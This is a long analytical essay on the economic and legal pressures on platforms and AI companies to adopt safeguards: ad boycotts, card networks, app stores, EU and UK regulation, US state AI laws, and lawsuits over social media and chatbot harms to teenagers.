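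Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports that Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands gave the court a simpler explanation, that X lost customers to competitors after Musk took over. The WFA settled in July 2026 and is no longer part of the appeal. Four months after winning in the lower court (Claims Journal, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, 2026), it promised not to restart GARM "or a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026).

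So X has got much of what it wanted, even though it has so far lost the lawsuit. Defending a case for two years is expensive even for the winner, and a marketing director who remembers GARM may not say why she is moving her budget. Critics outside the industry face similar pressure. The FTC has demanded documents from Media Matters, a group that publicised ads running beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and the group sued to block the demand. FIRE and the ACLU, two civil liberties organisations, supported Media Matters in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

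However, the litigation hasn't made brands buy ads on X. Its advertising revenue fell by about 18% in the year to mid-2026, while the FTC was winning its orders. Advertisers can still leave individually, but they can no longer jointly say what would bring them back. A platform that doesn't know which safeguard would bring advertisers back has less reason to pay for one.

### What card networks achieved at Pornhub

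Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments outside China, so they can put pressure on a business without organising a boycott. On 4 December 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites. Visa and Mastercard began reviewing their dealings with the site. On 8 December, Pornhub limited uploads to people who had verified their identity, and two days later both networks stopped handling payments on the site. On 14 December, Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, which cut its library from about 13.5 million videos to about 3 million.

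All this took ten days. The column itself was partly responsible, since Pornhub changed its upload rule before the networks left. But critics had complained about the site for years, and PayPal had left it in 2019 without a similar effect, presumably because customers could still pay by card.

The networks met all three conditions. Subscribers had no convenient substitute for a card, and the column had named Visa and Mastercard to millions of readers. Leaving also cost the networks almost nothing relative to their revenue, which was nearly $22 billion that year for Visa alone. In 2021, Mastercard required other adult sites to check the age and identity of uploaders and everyone shown, and to review material before publishing it.

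### Civitai and the limits of payment pressure

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models, including small add-on models that reproduce one person's face. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models, many of them on Civitai, for making deepfakes of identifiable people. About 96% of the models depicted women, and people had downloaded them nearly 15 million times.

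Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card payments still stopped on 20 May. Three days later it banned all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones, a step it had not taken despite years of complaints from outsiders. It told users that specialist payment companies had made this ban a condition of further talks, and also cited new laws against deepfakes.

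In July 2025, the technology site 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, where most content is unrelated to pornography. The pressure had worked on the company that depended on card payments, but people could still find models that reproduced a particular woman's face.

Payment pressure is also indiscriminate. That same month, after an Australian campaign group complained about games depicting rape and incest, the game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Mastercard said it hadn't assessed any game. But banks and payment processors stand between a card network and a shop, and each of them risks a penalty for being too lenient and gains little from a lawful but unpopular game. If each adds a small margin of caution, the shop ends up with a much stricter rule than the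 network's.

This creates false positives, and the game's maker has nobody to appeal to because she isn't the network's customer. Critics on the right have made a related complaint about banks. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that turn away customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. Card networks may therefore come to find it as legally difficult to withdraw as advertisers do.

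### What app stores achieved

Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its app store in November 2018 after child abuse images turned up on the site. About two weeks later, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content. The abuse images were already illegal and against Tumblr's rules. The ban went much further by covering legal adult content, perhaps because Tumblr couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Tumblr's monthly visits fell by almost 30% over the following two months, according to the web traffic firm SimilarWeb.

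Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, from their app stores after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Parler returned to Apple's store that spring with stricter moderation in its iPhone app only, and posts hidden there as hateful stayed visible on its website. An app store can therefore get a safeguard for its own customers that leaves the product unchanged for everyone else, much as advertisers settled for moving their ads.

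Larger companies are harder to threaten. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok from their stores over sexualised images of women and children. Both apps stayed available in the US, whatever Apple and Google told X in private.

### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year on an annualized basis from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the annualized rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion rate probably overstates what the ads earn in an ordinary month, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of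 the year.

Even so, advertisers account for only a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Total revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and $3 billion in advertising would be at most 15% of that. A boycott that removed half the advertising would reduce revenue by less than 8% of the 2025 rate, which would hurt OpenAI but be a much smaller loss than X has survived.

Meta's assistant depends on advertising more heavily but less directly. Meta earns almost all its money from ads, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with the assistant to help choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A brand can therefore help pay for the assistant without its name appearing beside an answer. Because Meta sells ads to millions of small advertisers, a boycott over the assistant would face the same difficulty as the 2020 boycott.

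Grok had about 1.9 million subscribers when SpaceX filed to sell shares, and X had another 4.4 million. SpaceX left open the possibility of ads in Grok, Social Media Today reports, but its large computing deals matter far more to its income. Anthropic has rejected ads and mocked OpenAI's plans for them in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to 杨 (2026) in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*.

Advertisers haven't publicly made any safeguard a condition of buying ads in these assistants. Their best-known complaint about ChatGPT has been that the ads weren't performing, which agencies were saying on LinkedIn in August, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI set some limits before anyone forced it to, saying it would keep ads away from users under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. These limits govern where ads appear, not how ChatGPT answers.

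Advertisers also risk less embarrassment on a chatbot than on social media. Thousands of people can see an ad beside a hateful post and share a picture of it, while usually only one person sees an ad beside a chatbot's answer. 杨 notes that OpenAI has promised that advertisers can't see private conversations. That protects users, but it also means that a brand can't check what its ad appeared next to. If a terrible conversation did become public with an ad in it, the advertiser's easiest demand would be for OpenAI to stop showing ads in similar conversations, which wouldn't stop a phishing email or fake nude picture from reaching its victim.

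Card networks and app stores have more power over small AI companies than over large ones. An app that sells fake nude pictures needs card payments and a place in an app store, and Visa and Apple would lose little by refusing it. OpenAI also sells subscriptions through both, but a card network that refused ChatGPT would anger millions of its cardholders, and large businesses can pay by bank transfer. The partners most able to leave a leading AI company are its business customers, and they have used that power mainly to get control over their own data.

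## Fines, legal duties and government pressure

Governments can put a price on abuse that no advertiser, card network or large customer complains about. Their usual tool is a fine, and the economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule instead of following it, F the fine, and q the chance that it has to pay. A company that cares only about money obeys when

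qF > G.

If breaking the rule gains the company $10 million and it thinks it has a one in five chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it. Obeying also has to make a fine less likely, because a fine the company expects to pay either way gives it no reason to obey.

Meta's staff were certain the company would be fined over scam ads and expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to Reuters stories reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. The scam ads with the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. On these figures, Meta could pay the largest penalty it expected and keep most of six months' revenue from those ads.

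Revenue overstates G because Meta could resell many of the slots. If it lost 50 cents on each $4 slot, as in the earlier example, removing these ads would cost it about $440 million every six months. Removing them would then be worthwhile if it avoided a $1 billion penalty every year, but not if it avoided only one such penalty in two years. How often regulators act can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

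Meta stood to lose more from rules making it liable for users' scam losses, which its staff calculated could cost it as much as $9.3 billion in Europe and Britain. Its payments under such rules would depend on how much users lost, so each scam it stopped would save it money.

### Taiwan's $180,000 fine

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but regulators weren't satisfied with what it did next. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

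Meta's staff had calculated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. This implies total advertising revenue there of about $1.9 billion a year. Fines on 10,600 ads would have equaled that revenue, and fines on fewer would have wiped out the profit. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than not complying, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

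Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. The threat of fines still worked because the total would have grown with every scam ad, whereas Meta could treat a single settlement as a fixed cost.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. The ministry's figures cover only two kinds of scam and a longer period, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and a website where people could report them. Meta's figure is therefore probably the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

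Both figures leave out the effect on other countries. Many scammers buy ads for several countries at once, and when Meta blocked them in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often in the other countries. Suppose a scammer pays for a million views, split equally between Taiwan and four other countries. If Meta moves Taiwan's share to the other four, people still see the ads a million times, with 25% more views in each of those four countries. Meta's staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that "this would go for harm as well."

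Rerouting also made compliance cheaper, since Meta recovered elsewhere much of the revenue it lost in Taiwan. But in briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, staff warned that the countries receiving more scams would probably crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

### The price of verifying every advertiser

Meta's staff estimated that a system to verify advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion to set up. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified could cut revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. A $1 billion penalty was far too small to justify these costs. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, so money was a bigger obstacle than technology.

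The $2 billion estimate is hard to confirm. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta the work would cost at least $20 per advertiser, and at that price $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks. Facebook reported just over nine million advertisers in 2020, so the estimate must include either much more than the checks or a huge number of short-lived accounts. Meta says it turned the vendor down because its process took too long.

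Google's example suggests that a large advertising business can afford verification. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and it had reached more than 90% by 2025. Meta considered doing the same and planned to announce this in early 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Meta staff recorded that the leadership had changed its mind, but not why.

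Meta later promised to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026. This is a real change, but unverified advertisers could still run many scams. The other 10% of revenue would be about $20 billion at 2025 levels, more than the $16 billion Meta once expected to earn in a year from all scams and banned goods.

### How Meta delayed regulators

In its documents, Meta called its policy on advertiser verification "reactive only", meaning it would accept verification worldwide only if lawmakers required it. A "general global playbook" set out how to slow lawmakers down. Under this plan, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme a year before an expected law and ask regulators to let it run. After six months, it would verify "new and risky" advertisers to gain more time. If a law came anyway, staff would keep asking for an extension.

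In Hong Kong, Meta helped financial regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter instead of binding rules. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development." The regulators said verification was only one of several ways to protect investors, and that they had no power to impose it themselves.

Meta also made scam ads harder for officials to find. Japanese regulators were judging its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Staff identified the celebrity names and keywords people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. They said the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, they had gone four days without finding one. A prominent legislator praised the improvement,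 and Japan didn't require the verification Meta had feared. Meta then made lists of likely search terms for other countries.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said this is not misleading because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from Facebook and Instagram. Each deletion did help. But suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulator's usual searches would find 200 of them. Deleting those 200 would remove only 2% of the scams, yet the regulator's searches would find none. In the deterrence formula, Meta would have lowered q much more than it lowered the number of scams.

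Stone also denied that Meta tries to stall regulation and said that verification is "not a silver bullet". Meta's 29% figure supports his point about verification. Meta has also changed the library so that its systems recheck every ad that appears in a search. This seems plainly useful because it gives them a second chance to catch scams.

### What the EU and UK laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act give regulators more tools than keyword searches. The EU act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% or more of the EU's population visit each month. Their duties include assessing risks such as the spread of illegal content, taking steps to reduce them, paying for independent audits and giving researchers data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The maximum fine under the EU act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta,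 that would be about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue, twelve times the largest penalty its staff had anticipated.

Platforms in Britain have had legal duties on illegal content since March 2025 and on protecting children since July 2025, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

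The EU act also makes the largest platforms publish how many people moderate content in each of the EU's official languages, but it sets no minimum. In May 2024 the European Commission noticed from X's reports that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% in about six months and had gone from covering eleven EU languages to seven. The Commission demanded more information, but the fine it imposed on X nineteen months later was for other breaches.

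Audits have the same weakness as other forms of disclosure. They can't make a company spend money if it is willing to publish a bad result, unless a customer, court or regulator acts on that result. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would invade adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

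### What enforcement has changed

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for breaching transparency rules. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its public ad archive was unreliable. The Commission also objected to how X restricted researchers' access to data. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, quotes the plan that the Commission later accepted, in which X promised to give eligible researchers free data and to speed up its ad archive, which had been taking 200 seconds to respond. The plan should make it easier for outsiders to spot scams on X, but it doesn't require X to rehire moderators.

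The Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case that dealt more directly with staffing. It found that AliExpress hadn't properly evaluated whether it had enough people to review potentially illegal products, and that its system for detecting such products didn't work properly. Even here, the law didn't specify how many reviewers were enough.

Meta has avoided one fine by promising to make it easier to report posts and challenge its decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvement superficial and points out that wrongful account bans remain a problem. Easier reporting also helps only if Meta acts on the reports, and in 2023 it rarely acted on reports of scam messages.

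The European Commission's provisional findings on scam ads could cost Meta much more, with a maximum fine of $12 billion. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers and give its human reviewers adequate training and resources. If Meta's riskiest scam ads kept earning $3.5 billion every six months, they brought in about $19 billion worldwide in the 32 months between the start of the investigation and the findings. If a quarter of that came from the EU, the maximum fine would have outweighed the revenue only if Meta had seen at least a 39% chance of receiving it. The Commission has not fined any platform close to that much under the act, so Meta had reason to expect a smaller fine.

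British fines have mostly gone unpaid. By October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines worth more than £7 million to 11 providers, but only two providers had paid, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Parliament from Ofcom's head of online safety (Griffiths, 2026). They paid £135,000, or about 2% of the total. Most of the fined companies are small and based abroad, and some arranged their ownership to avoid enforcement. Ofcom is still pursuing the debts.

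Some of these companies change their behaviour anyway. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as it received fines totalling £730,000. The threat of being blocked may explain this better than the fines. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its income from Britain, but only while the site is still breaking its duties. Griffiths complains that an unpaid fine isn't enough grounds for such an order. A foreign site can therefore avoid being blocked by starting to check ages, even if it never pays the fine.

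Larger companies have property in Britain that bailiffs can seize, so they have more reason to negotiate. In May 2026, X agreed to review reported hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. Ofcom (2026) said these targets would give British users "some of the strongest protections on X globally". Ofcom is collecting quarterly figures from X for a year. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that the first figures showed faster reviews, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removes illegal posts. This is predictable, because moderators can meet a target for speed by making wrong decisions quickly.

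So far, enforcement has changed companies' systems more than their staffing. Meta and TikTok both cut moderators in Dublin in 2026, when the EU act already applied to them. A company that must reduce a risk but can choose the method tends to choose the cheapest one, and AI moderation costs less than human moderation.

It is also too early to tell how much the new systems help. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of British children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months of the child-safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Companies were still introducing age checks then, so later figures may be better.

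### Laws for AI developers

The platform laws cover some AI products. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the coming months (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

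Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover all AI chatbots. Ofcom (2026) set out the limits in February 2026 while investigating sexualised images that X's chatbot Grok had made. The act covers what people share on X, but not a separate chatbot that interacts only with its own user, can't search the web and can't produce pornography.

Three American states have laws specifically for developers of the most advanced models. All three laws require a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will manage severe risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois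 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | What a company must disclose | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, audits and moderator numbers | Reduce the risks, and let users report posts and appeal |
| UK Online Safety Act | Transparency reports, from the largest services | Limit illegal content and protect children |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 15 days | Follow its own framework and protect whistleblowers |
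| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Follow its own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A safety framework | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The fines in the state laws are small compared with developers' revenue. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $90 million a day. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day.

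A $1 million fine can make a company publish a document. If writing a framework costs $500,000 and the company sees a 60% chance of being fined for not having one, it expects to save $100,000 by writing it. But the same fine can't justify a filter that costs $10 million a year, even if the company is certain to be fined, unless a court counts many separate violations.

A company also writes its own framework. It may break the law if it promises a specific filter and later removes it, but it can probably remove the filter legally if it promised only "appropriate safeguards". Small fines for broken promises could therefore encourage companies to make vague ones, though a vague framework may put off business customers who read it.

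The Illinois audits should raise the chance that a company pays a fine, because they make violations harder to hide. If an audit raises the chance of paying a $1 million fine from 10% to 80%, the expected fine grows from $100,000 to $800,000, which is still much less than the filter costs. An auditor's finding could matter more if customers or investors learn of it. Incident reports can also give a prosecutor or journalist evidence to act on, as X's moderator numbers did for the Commission.

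Under the European law, a 6% fine on revenue of $20 billion a year could cost OpenAI $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times New York's maximum for a first violation. That is enough to make an expensive safeguard worthwhile even if OpenAI thinks a fine is unlikely.

### When governments oppose safeguards

Anthropic's largest dispute with a government began because the company restricted use of its models. The US military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label usually meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

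*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the legal fight that followed. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic lost little business with the military. Its 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over two days of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost it much more, because it discourages other customers. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

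The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful weapons the military uses. A general also can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. These concerns justify buying from another supplier, but they are a weaker justification for a designation that also deters customers who don't object to Anthropic's terms.

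The restrictions are terms of use rather than filters, but Anthropic also gives up revenue through them to prevent harm to others. It kept them after the government had made the consequences clear, which is better evidence of conviction than keeping a safeguard that helps it sell a model.

In June, the same administration pushed for stricter safeguards through its export controls on Fable 5. The government can therefore reduce an AI company's sales if it considers the company's safeguards too strict, as in February, or too weak, as in June.

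Some people close to the administration object to safety staff in principle. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, David Sacks (2026), an investor whom Trump brought into the White House in 2025 to advise on AI, attacked a plan for outside groups to evaluate AI companies. He wrote that social media companies had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents, and that the plan would put "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about dangerous AI.

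His concern about accountability is fair, because nobody elects the evaluators and an alarming statement from one can badly damage a company. But he describes trust and safety only as policing opinions, which leaves out most of the work, such as catching phishing, fraud and images of child abuse. Evaluators who test whether a model helps people make biological weapons aren't judging political opinions either.

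The accusation has affected visa policy. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in areas such as content moderation or online safety. Staff were told to try to refuse visas to anyone they found responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. Foreign engineers might reasonably avoid jobs that could later lead to a visa refusal, which would make it harder for companies to hire safety staff.

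American officials have also tried to weaken the foreign laws. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with European or British rules could break US consumer law. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X in its case to annul the €120 million fine. The Commission replied that it had "a solid case" and a sovereign right to make its own laws.

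This support lowers q even if the fine stands, because other American companies may now expect their government to defend them. Ferguson's warning adds a possible penalty for applying a European rule in the United States. The cheapest response to both is to add the safeguard only where the law requires it, as Meta did with verification in Taiwan and OpenAI did with its text watermark in the EU.

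## Lawsuits and insurance

The size of a fine depends on the rule a company broke, while damages in a lawsuit depend mainly on what the victim lost. The filter described earlier costs $5 million a year, saves the company and its customers $2 million, and saves outsiders $20 million. It would pay for itself if outsiders could recover more than 15% of their losses in court, because 15% of $20 million equals the remaining $3 million of its cost.

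Many victims recover nothing because they can't tell which company to sue, as with the pensioner who fell for a phishing email. But a parent who finds months of chatbot conversations on a child's phone can identify the company.

American plaintiffs can also demand a company's internal documents and question its executives under oath, and a trial makes much of this public. If the documents show that the company knew of a danger and ignored it, a jury can add punitive damages to the compensation. An ignored warning therefore raises the company's expected loss from leaving abuse alone, which is L in the ban threshold formula.

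### Section 230 and suits over design

In 1991, a federal court in New York ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for defamatory statements in a forum it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, a state court ruled that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it screened what people wrote. Together, the rulings gave services a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

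US courts have shielded platforms from liability for users' posts even when a victim had warned the platform about a post. Platforms therefore face damages close to zero for most harmful posts in the United States.

Plaintiffs in product design suits try to avoid Section 230 by blaming features the platform built. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. Lawyers suing Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles likewise focused on features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The distinction between design and content isn't always clear, since autoplay's ability to hold people's attention also depends on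 the videos it plays.

Section 230 may not cover text that an AI system writes. It protects a service from liability for information that "another" provider supplied, and anyone who helps create information, even in part, counts as a provider of it. A chatbot that composes a new answer seems to meet that description, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. An AI company would have a better claim to protection if its chatbot only quoted a web page. The company can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. Still, an AI company probably faces more legal risk from a dangerous answer than a social network does from a user's post with the same words.

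### The social media trials of 2026

| Case | Main claim | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta misled the public about children's safety | Jury verdict on 24 March; judge's order on 6 August | $942 million |
| Los Angeles, first trial | Meta and YouTube designed their platforms negligently | Jury verdict on 25 March | $6 million |
| Federal court, state attorneys general | Meta designed addictive products and lied about the danger | Settlement on 26 August | Up to $18 billion over ten years |
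| New Mexico, privacy and moderation | Meta misled people about data and content rules | Jury verdict on 25 September; judge's order on 21 October | $25 billion |
| Los Angeles, second trial | Four platforms encouraged compulsive use | All four settled by 2 November | Private settlements |

The first Los Angeles plaintiff was Kaley, aged 20, who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

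Meta takes in the $6 million Kaley won about every 12 minutes, but the case could influence thousands of others. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, the companies would owe $18 billion. That may be why they settled the next case. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled last, after the trial had begun.

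New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta relied on a consumer protection law from 1970. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). They imposed $375 million in penalties, and the judge later added $567 million. The judge also ordered Meta to improve how it handles reports of child sexual abuse, limit how its chatbots interact with children, and cap the hours that people under 17 spend on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal.

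Meta's $18 billion settlement with 52 attorneys general came a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the company agreed to a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that only a parent can lift, and to stop showing them counts of likes. The deal also released Meta from claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, so the $18 billion covers more than the harm to teenagers.

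Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion for the settlement, and its quarterly operating profit fell by 37%. Its revenue still rose by 26% and its daily users by 3%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). These increases don't show that the time limit is harmless to Meta, because the deal still needed a court's approval when the parties announced it, and a teenager whom the app shuts out after two hours still counts as a daily user. Meta seems to have worried about losing those hours to competitors, since it called on YouTube and TikTok to set limits too, according to Holt (2026), in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*.

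New Mexico had refused to join the settlement and took its claims over Cambridge Analytica and content moderation to trial alone. Jurors found 26 of Meta's statements misleading and multiplied that number by the number of people in the state who might have seen them, which gave more than 43 million violations. The law allowed a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, or more than $219 billion in total. The judge chose $25 billion, which grows by 15% a year until Meta pays (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

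*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce Meta's penalty. The state didn't have to prove that any particular person had seen or relied on a statement by Meta. The penalty works out at about $11,900 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents, including those who didn't use Facebook. It therefore resembles a very large fine more than damages. Investors seemed unworried. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement.

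Meta was punished in both New Mexico cases for what it told the public. A company can reduce that risk by making its product as safe as it claims or by claiming less. Claiming less doesn't protect it from suits over negligent design, because a dangerous feature is still dangerous if the company says nothing about it.

### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, the company's app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia argued that the company had designed the app to seem human and draw children into intimate conversations.

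In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product, at least for the claims about its design, and wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, before an appeals court could rule on either point.

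The company announced some safeguards on the day of the filing, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. It must have been working on them already, though it may have timed the announcement to respond to the suit. In December 2024, within days of a suit by two Texas families, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced its most costly safeguard, an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, so the lawsuit was only one of several pressures.

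Character.AI said fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that earlier restrictions had already driven away much of its teenage audience, and that he expected more to leave. Based on the 10% figure, the company would probably lose only a small share of its users, but total use could fall by more because teenagers may have chatted for longer than adults. Some teenagers had probably also lied about their age.

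### OpenAI's parental controls and age estimates

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but OpenAI never ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

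| Safeguard | Announced | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025, the day of the Raine suit | 29 September 2025 |
| Age estimation | 16 September 2025 | From January 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | August 2026, after Florida's suit and before the eight states' |

The parental controls let a parent link accounts, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI introduced them 34 days after the suit, much sooner than a court could have ordered them. The timing is good evidence that the suit sped up their release, although OpenAI was also facing heavy press coverage.

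Age estimation uses signals such as a person's behaviour to predict whether an account belongs to a minor. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the stricter settings, and adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. If adults far outnumber minors, even a small error rate will restrict many adults by mistake, as with account bans and request filters.

The best clue to how much use OpenAI lost is indirect. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This growth target doesn't show how many people had left or whether the safeguards were the reason.

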